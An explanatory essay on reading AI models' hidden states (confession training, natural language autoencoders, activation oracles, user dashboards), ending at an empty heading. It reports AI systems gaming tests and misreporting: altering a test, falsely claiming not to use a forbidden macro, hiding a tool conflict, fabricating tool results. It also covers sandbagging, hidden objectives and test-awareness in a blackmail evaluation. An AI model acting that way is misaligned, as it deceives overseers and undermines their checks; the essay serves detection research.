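When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it argued that this works only if the model can write freely. It therefore did not want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

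Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or nothing for current Claude models, and says this is to prevent misuse. Google has offered summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning since 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed its full reasoning to both chat users and developers.

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is stronger than it may first appear. If users could read the raw chain of thought, the company would be under pressure to train the model to make it polite and presentable, which can make it less informative. This is a reason to protect the chain of thought from such training, but it doesn't explain why independent researchers, for example, should not read it. Competitive advantage, which OpenAI also cites, benefits the company more than the user.

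### How to tell refusal from inability

If a model says "I have no information about your gender", it may have formed no view of the user's gender. It may have formed one that it can't access when it composes a reply, or it may have learned to deny it. The sentence is the same in all three cases. How much a denial should change one's mind follows from Bayes' rule, here applied to whether the model has the information:

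odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial | has it) / P(denial | lacks it)

Suppose a model that lacks the information always denies having it, and a model trained to conceal the information denies having it 95% of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds that the model is concealing the information by 0.95, which barely changes them. Asking the same question again doesn't help much, because both models will mostly give the same answer.

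Researchers therefore look for situations where the two models would behave differently. They can check whether the information influences other answers, as it did when Gemma gave advice suited to one gender. They can also change whatever makes the model withhold the information, such as the format, the language or the role it plays. If the information then appears, the model must have had it, provided that it could not have guessed it or read it in the new prompt. If researchers start a reply with "My secret is", even a model without the secret will name something, so the answers count as evidence only if they are right more often than that model's answers.

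A failed attempt to get information out of a model is much harder to interpret than a successful one. If ten methods recover nothing, the model may lack the information, or another method might have worked. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models seemed to lack the ability. Training them on a few good demonstrations often restored it fully, which suggests that further training is a stronger test than questioning. But training can also teach a model something new, so researchers have to check that a model without the hidden ability doesn't learn it just as quickly.

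Sometimes refusal and inability both keep a model from reporting something. After Macar and colleagues suppressed Gemma-3-27B's tendency to refuse, it reported far more injected thoughts but still missed 36% of those injected. The experiment doesn't show whether the model couldn't detect the ones it missed or whether some other tendency stopped it from reporting them.

### Training models to confess

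Recovering withheld information case by case takes a lot of work, so developers would prefer models that volunteer it. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method for this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model gives its normal answer, it is asked to write a second text, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them and mentions any doubts or ambiguities.

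During training, another model scores the confession only on its honesty, and nothing in the confession can lower the answer's score. Suppose a coding agent has altered a test so that its faulty program passes. In ordinary training, it would lose the reward for passing if it admitted this. With separate scores, it keeps that reward and gets another for the admission. Joglekar and colleagues expect this to encourage honesty as long as admitting a fault is an easier way to get a high honesty score than inventing a convincing cover story.

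They tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, with tests designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating on a task or ignoring instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure combines two rates:

P(misbehaves and doesn't confess) = P(misbehaves) × P(doesn't confess | misbehaves)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases and kept quiet about 22% of those, it would have hidden misbehavior in 4.4% of all cases. The 4.4% figure therefore does not mean that the model admitted about 96% of its faults. The model often confessed even before the new training, which made it only modestly more honest.

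Confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it, and OpenAI presented the work as a proof of concept. The method depends on a judge that can recognise a false confession, and recognising one gets harder as the model's work gets harder to check. A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as a fault. It might admit that it skipped a missing file, because the user had asked for all the files. ChatGPT's guess that Viégas was a man broke no instruction, so a confession limited to broken instructions would probably have left it out.

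## Can unspoken information be read from a model's activations?

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on its own account of itself. Probes can detect only properties that someone has already thought to look for, such as the user's gender. Newer tools translate activations into ordinary English, which may mention things nobody thought to ask about. A language model does the translating, so the result can be fluent but wrong, like a chatbot's answer.

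### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a passage of English. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The method is a bit like describing a picture over the phone to a friend who has to draw it, and then judging the description by how close the drawing comes to the picture. It works like this:

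1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation *h* at one token, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give *h* to the verbalizer, a copy of the same model. It receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy that has just the layers up to the one *h* came from. It produces *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation.
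4. Measure the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

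Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because a copy that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They did the rest of the training with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier style.

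A description can achieve a low squared error without being true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. The descriptions are in English because of the penalty and the warm start, which consists of another model's guesses.

### A planned rhyme and an ignored tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

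To check that this plan mattered, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the results to steer the model at the line break.

With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the same description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer that was not in the prompt.

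In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum using a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

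Researchers checked the explanation by tracing which features inside the network contributed to the answer, a method others had used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. A feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The user got the right answer but would naturally have assumed it came from the tool.

### Does a model know that it is being tested?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test, the test shows little about how it will behave in real use. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but it can also recognise one without saying so, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness.

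One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a transcript as aware if even one description referred to a test. Because this rule is generous, they also checked how often it flagged ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a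 rate below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Measured awareness was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its belief and checked whether the measurement followed:

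- **Tests and real use.** Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations than in real use.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

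In the blackmail test, by contrast, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model voiced it. One reason is that the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and the model voiced its suspicion in only a short part of it. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions showed no sign of it. A reading that finds no awareness is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

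Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the results don't show that the model holds a belief, because an activation that only registered an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the realism edits, but weaker against the steering result, because that direction came from an explicit statement about testing. However, steering shows only that the NLA detects the direction when researchers add it, not that the same direction was active when the model took an ordinary test.

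### Thinking about the grader

NLAs have also revealed signs that models consider how someone will score their work. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler version with Opus 4.6. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. This edit, unlike the one to the rhyme, did not include the answer they were looking for.

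Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but doubt that it has to be a belief about rewards. It could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The behaviour was also fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward in the formula and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

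Testing a model with a planted secret is fairer, because the researchers know the right answer. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. These included biases toward recipes with chocolate and against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

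Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as an automated auditor of this model, which it could talk to and investigate with various tools. The audit succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, so finding out about the chocolate was not enough.

Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of investigations with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations. The NLA mainly helped it connect the odd behaviours to their common cause and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. When the auditor could search the data that contained the invented documents, it did well by searching alone, and the NLA didn't help.

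The result also depended on which layer the researchers used. They trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The researchers had built the verbalizer from the model with the hidden objective, so the verbalizer's weights contained traces of the invented documents. If a description named the Oxford study, the name may have come from the activation or from those weights. The source matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it added chocolate to an omelette.

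### Other ways to read an activation

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set. Training doesn't name these features, so a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. In the audit, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

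An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. These included questions about a hidden system prompt ("What is the assistant's tone?"), yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activation.

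They tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. A single direct question recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

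| Tool | What the researcher provides | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A property and labelled examples | A score for that property | Finds only what someone thought to look for |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels for the features, after training | A list of active features | Can miss concepts that are rare in its training text |
| Activation oracle | A question | An answer in words | The question can suggest a plausible guess |
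| NLA | Nothing specific | A description in words | Invents details |

A question can cause an oracle to give a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

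An NLA receives no such cue. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and in one case the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They probably wouldn't have found this data by questioning the model.

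Probes need much less compute than NLAs and can't produce made-up explanations. An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. When the property is known in advance, as in Viégas's question, a good probe may be the better choice, although it still has to outperform a classifier that reads only the text.

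### Comparing the inside with the written reasoning

Researchers can also use internal readings to check a chain of thought. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector called VERITAS. The detector uses Anthropic's method for finding the reportable part of an activation to estimate which words each activation makes a model more likely to write. It then tracks those words across layers and over the course of the reasoning. On one set of questions, the internal words and the visible text developed more similarly in faithful chains of thought than in unfaithful ones.

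A classifier trained on these internal patterns was right about 75% of the time with a Qwen model and 74% with a Llama model, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternatives reached 66% and 64%. Language models that judged only the text scored 58% and 50%, but they were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

VERITAS used activations recorded while the Qwen and Llama models read chains of thought, most of which came from other models, such as GPT-4o-mini. The detector therefore mostly used one model's reaction to another model's reasoning, so these figures don't show that it detects a mismatch between a model's text and the process that produced it. That reaction can be a useful sign of suspicious text, but it can't reveal a reason that the original model left out unless the text contains some trace of it.

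### Reliable themes and invented details

The main objection to NLAs and activation oracles is that they turn activations into language, and language models confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by comparing NLAs' claims with the text the model was reading. In one case, an NLA correctly described a passage as about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

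*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the NLA for Opus 4.6 was accurate on 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of claims about people and other named things, and 24% of claims about details. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to repeated claims.

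Tests of the verbalizer's reliability could cover only claims that a reader can check against the text. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked this way. Themes and repeated claims may also be more reliable when the text can't confirm them, but nobody has shown this. Repetition is also weaker evidence if the verbalizer makes the same mistake at every token.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short phase at the end of training. In this phase, a language model judge rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They told the judge to ignore anything it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. The method therefore does not directly reward accuracy about that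 inner state, which is what researchers most want to know about.

More training of the usual kind doesn't solve the problem either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved early on, but some later got worse even as the reconstructions kept improving. One of these measured how often the NLA named a plausible technique when the model solved a maths problem without writing anything down.

### What a good reconstruction proves

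Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the NLA's description contains a list of those words and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The reconstructor may then do just as well if the claim is replaced with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

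Two experiments with NLAs for a small Qwen model support this argument. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in the descriptions with false ones and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse, so it seems to depend more on the gist of a description than on its details.

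The other experiment, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, changed the warm start. The researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries and trained an NLA on them. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false descriptions were often loosely on topic and usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activations. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

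Training did remove text that served no purpose. When every summary in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Training for reconstruction thus makes a verbalizer's descriptions more informative but does very little to make them accurate.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. In the telephone example, suppose you and your friend have agreed that "cat" means "dog". The drawing will come out perfectly, but anyone listening in will expect a cat. Dingeto found private codes of this kind in small artificial models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs, whose descriptions still worked after being paraphrased or translated into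 French.

Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. Each test item paired a true account of a conversation with false accounts that changed one or two claims. A language model read the NLA's description and ranked the accounts. The score is the share of the distance between ranking with shuffled descriptions and perfect ranking:

| Evidence the language model read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
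|---|---|---|
| The NLA's description | 12% | about 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

Readers were much better at matching descriptions to conversations, which fits the distinction between identifying and explaining. Poor results on facts that can be checked are a reason for caution about those that can't, even though nobody needs an NLA to find out what is in a conversation they can read.

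### Do the descriptions explain behaviour?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone with an NLA understands a model's unexpected behaviour in everyday tasks better than someone who has only read the transcript. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a function that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the code called two values "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were "a" and "b".

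Claude Opus 4.8 read such transcripts and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. Similarly, Denamganaï found that a probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused a model's answer, but that the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

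Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also question how much the NLA contributed to four of Anthropic's case studies, including the rhyme, the rigged tool and the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. That makes the discoveries less impressive, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have made them easier to guess.

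These results don't contradict the audit. A secret trained into a model can show up in an activation as an out-of-place concept, such as a reward model in the middle of a recipe. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so a description that mentions it adds nothing for someone who has read the prompt. NLAs seem better suited to detecting out-of-place concepts than to explaining how one thing led to another.

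Bazzani and Mossing provide the most direct evidence that NLAs can reveal information a model doesn't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books, and essays by people with different native languages, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period, or the essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Viégas and Wattenberg described a similar situation, in which a model has picked up something about a person that it does not put into words. The NLA's advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

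The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B a broken tool and selected cases in which it made up the missing result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the made-up text contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm, but results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of their NLA.

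### Why not just ask the model?

One way to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested is to ask it afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they prefer an NLA for two reasons.

A model answering a later question can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, so its answer shows what it can work out now rather than what it had recognised at the time. A verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less to draw new conclusions from. But it is still a full language model, and the researchers admit that it could add inferences of its own.

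The other reason is that a model that hides something from its users may also hide it when researchers ask. The verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation thoroughly, so it may report what the model would deny. This is plausible, and the audit gives it some support, but the argument would be more convincing if the reward also depended on the description being true.

The case for NLAs is therefore strongest when researchers use them to form a hypothesis and then test it another way, as Anthropic recommends and as they did with the training data behind the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are available mainly for ordinary behaviour. If a model in real use had a secret aim that nobody had planted, researchers might have only the NLA's description as evidence.

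## Would a display of internal states help people who use chatbots?

A natural language autoencoder can write hundreds of tokens about a single activation, far more than most people would read while asking a chatbot for advice. Viégas and Wattenberg imagined a simpler display for ordinary users, a panel of gauges next to the conversation. Researchers have since built several of these panels and tested them with users, who mostly liked them, but there is less evidence that the panels improve people's judgement.

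### The proposed dashboard

Part of the argument for gauges comes from the history of machines. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reports a talk in which Viégas described the first steam locomotives. Their drivers could start and stop them but could not measure things such as water consumption, and some locomotives exploded and killed people. Engineers later built dynamometer cars, which were railway carriages full of measuring instruments, and safety improved. Most car drivers today don't understand how a car works, but its dashboard lets them use it safely.

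The 2023 essay sketches a similar panel for a chatbot. In its mock-up, readings from the user model and the system model appear to the left of the conversation, and users choose which to see. If a reading changes suddenly, for example from fact to fiction, the panel highlights it in orange, because even a normally unimportant feature may matter when it shifts. Viégas and Wattenberg would also give some states a special warning, like a car's low-fuel light. One candidate is a negative judgement of the user, such as the one Microsoft's Bing chatbot expressed in early 2023 when it told someone, "You have not been a good user."

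They recommend plain dials and lights over cartoon faces, since a face would suggest much more about the system than the data support. They also propose that companies offering a model to other developers send data about its internal state along with the model's text. Each product could then display the data in its own way, for example with small lights on a voice assistant.

Unstable readings could still be useful. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. If a chatbot's reading flickered between "child" and "adult", the user could clear up the confusion by stating their age.

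The comparison with cars is limited, though, because engineers can check a fuel gauge by measuring the fuel in the tank, while researchers have to test a probe indirectly, for example by steering.

### TalkTuner

Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues built the TalkTuner dashboard in 2024 around their probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It displays Llama-2-Chat's current estimate of each attribute, with a confidence level. The estimates change during the conversation. According to Weaver, even a greeting may move the age reading from "child" to "adult", and mentioning a transistor radio may move it to "older adult". Users can correct an estimate with a slider, which steers the model towards the chosen value.

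The probes identified users' attributes with high accuracy in role-played conversations, but people already know their own age and gender. They need a gauge to show what the model has inferred about them, especially when the inference is wrong. If a chatbot takes Viégas for a man, the gauge should read "male" rather than her actual gender. Conversations written to make the attribute obvious can't show how well a gauge works in such cases.

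Changing an estimate and comparing the answers is more informative than only viewing it. Harvard Magazine describes how one of Viégas's students asked Llama 2 about travelling from Boston to Hawaii. The model offered direct and indirect flights when the student raised its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, but falsely said there were no direct flights when the student lowered it. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The example shows that the estimate can affect what a user learns, but it doesn't show that the displayed estimate is correct when nobody has changed it.

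Chen and colleagues report that the nineteen students in the user study appreciated seeing the internal state, and that it helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. The effect on trust seems to have been mixed. Weaver writes that some users felt validated by the readings while others felt watched. One user said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

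Because the study had so few participants, it is better evidence of how people react to a dashboard than of how much the dashboard helps them. A user could also look for the same bias in an ordinary chat by claiming to be rich and then poor. But they would first have to suspect that wealth affected the chatbot's answers, and seeing a gauge labelled "socioeconomic status" would give them a reason to.

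### Gauges for the chatbot's own behaviour

Later work examined the system model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a circular chart with predictions, based on the model's activations, of how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise its instructions.

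The participants seemed to need the help, because before they saw any chart they expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the activations indicated. Those who got the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their instructions no more often than those who didn't get it, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

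They did trust their chatbots more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is concerning, because people would trust a chatbot more without understanding it better. Some of the gauges were also poor. Karny and colleagues tested them on instructions written to produce different levels of each trait. The intended level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the readings for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination.

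The same researchers then built a display that changes during the conversation and tested it with 246 people. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, compute a score for each of six traits:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here *a* is the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model replies, and *v* is the direction for the trait, such as empathy. The score measures how far the activation extends in that direction, in lengths of *v*. The researchers then rescale the scores so that users can compare traits. After each message, the display also shows which trait has changed most, with a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic". This note is similar to the signal for sudden changes in the 2023 essay.

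Everyone first chatted without a display. For a second conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to no display, a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, or the changing display. After ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. Their error was

error = √( (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² )

where the score for each trait is its average over the conversation. People with either display made smaller errors than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation (0.36). The changing display beat the fixed chart by a similar amount (0.32). Most of the benefit came with a chatbot that would play any character the user proposed, whose behaviour was harder to judge. People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, while people with one did not.

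The result has a serious weakness, because the study measured people's judgement against the same scores that the display showed. Someone who ignored the conversation and averaged the readings could score almost perfectly. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation rather than copy a single reading. That is true, but averaging several readings doesn't require much understanding of the chatbot either.

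One participant in the study asked for advice on making friends, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative throughout, so the study counted this rating as a large error. The activations may have contained a coldness that the text concealed, or the gauge may have been wrong. The study can't show which, because no independent readers rated the replies. Another participant saw a fixed chart that indicated mild empathy, but relied on the text and found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". That judgment matched later scores that the chart didn't show.

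The gauges also responded unevenly. For a chatbot with ordinary assistant instructions, messages written to make it more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages written to make it more sycophantic raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the gauge failed to detect the change.

*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared an ordinary chat with interfaces that steer a model's activations to suit a user's preferences, for instance about cost. The user sets these preferences with a slider, or the system infers them. *VizCopilot* (2025) added a visual panel to a workplace assistant to give people more control over the material it draws on, rather than over its internal state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in a small Llama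 model. A deception gauge would resemble the safety warnings in the 2023 essay, but designers first need a reliable probe.

### Where conversation does better

Dashboards also have drawbacks, because a user has to know where to look and how to read them, whereas anyone can type a question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, with a model that predicts diabetes from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

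Their system, TalkToModel, uses a language model to translate a question into a command. A separate program runs the command on the diabetes model and puts the result into a prepared sentence. When a user asks what would happen if patients over 30 had a body mass index 10 points higher, the program changes the data, runs the predictions again and reports the new percentages. Each answer therefore comes from a new calculation, unlike a chatbot's explanation of its own reasons.

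The researchers compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard offering similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five questions with each tool and could say that the answer was impossible to determine.

| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
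|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Machine-learning group | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |
| Machine-learning group | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that healthcare workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They and the machine-learning group also answered about twice as fast with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 for the dashboard. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required users to open the right tab, select a patient and sort a list.

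This is a large advantage, but the questions had definite answers, and participants could tell from them what to look for. The 13 machine-learning specialists made no mistakes with TalkToModel, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues found in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (May 2026) that the advantage of asking a chatbot depends on the task. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard, both with the same data about a simulated factory. The managers completed three tasks. The first was an easy one, finding the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required them to combine more information.

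| Difficulty | Accuracy score out of 100, chatbot | Accuracy score, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93 | 86 | 81 | 118 |
| Medium | 87 | 83 | 209 | 181 |
| High | 47 | 50 | 380 | 339 |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easy task. They were also slightly more accurate, but this is less certain because one analysis in the study supports it and another does not. On the harder tasks, the differences in time and accuracy could be due to chance. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot at every level of difficulty, but the benefit was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest. They were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone.

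Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes it easier to get started, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once for people to compare and check. In a chat, earlier answers scroll away and the user has to remember them. The researchers recommend combining the two interfaces. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and practice. A stronger model than GPT-4o might also do better on the hardest task.

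Neither experiment tested a display of a chatbot's internal state. TalkToModel and the dashboard it was compared with showed the predictions of a separate diabetes model, and the factory tools showed machine data. The results are therefore evidence about how people should get information once a system makes it available. An interface that answered "What age do you think I am?" with a probe's reading would combine conversation with measurement, but the user would still have to think of the question.

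### An older argument about control

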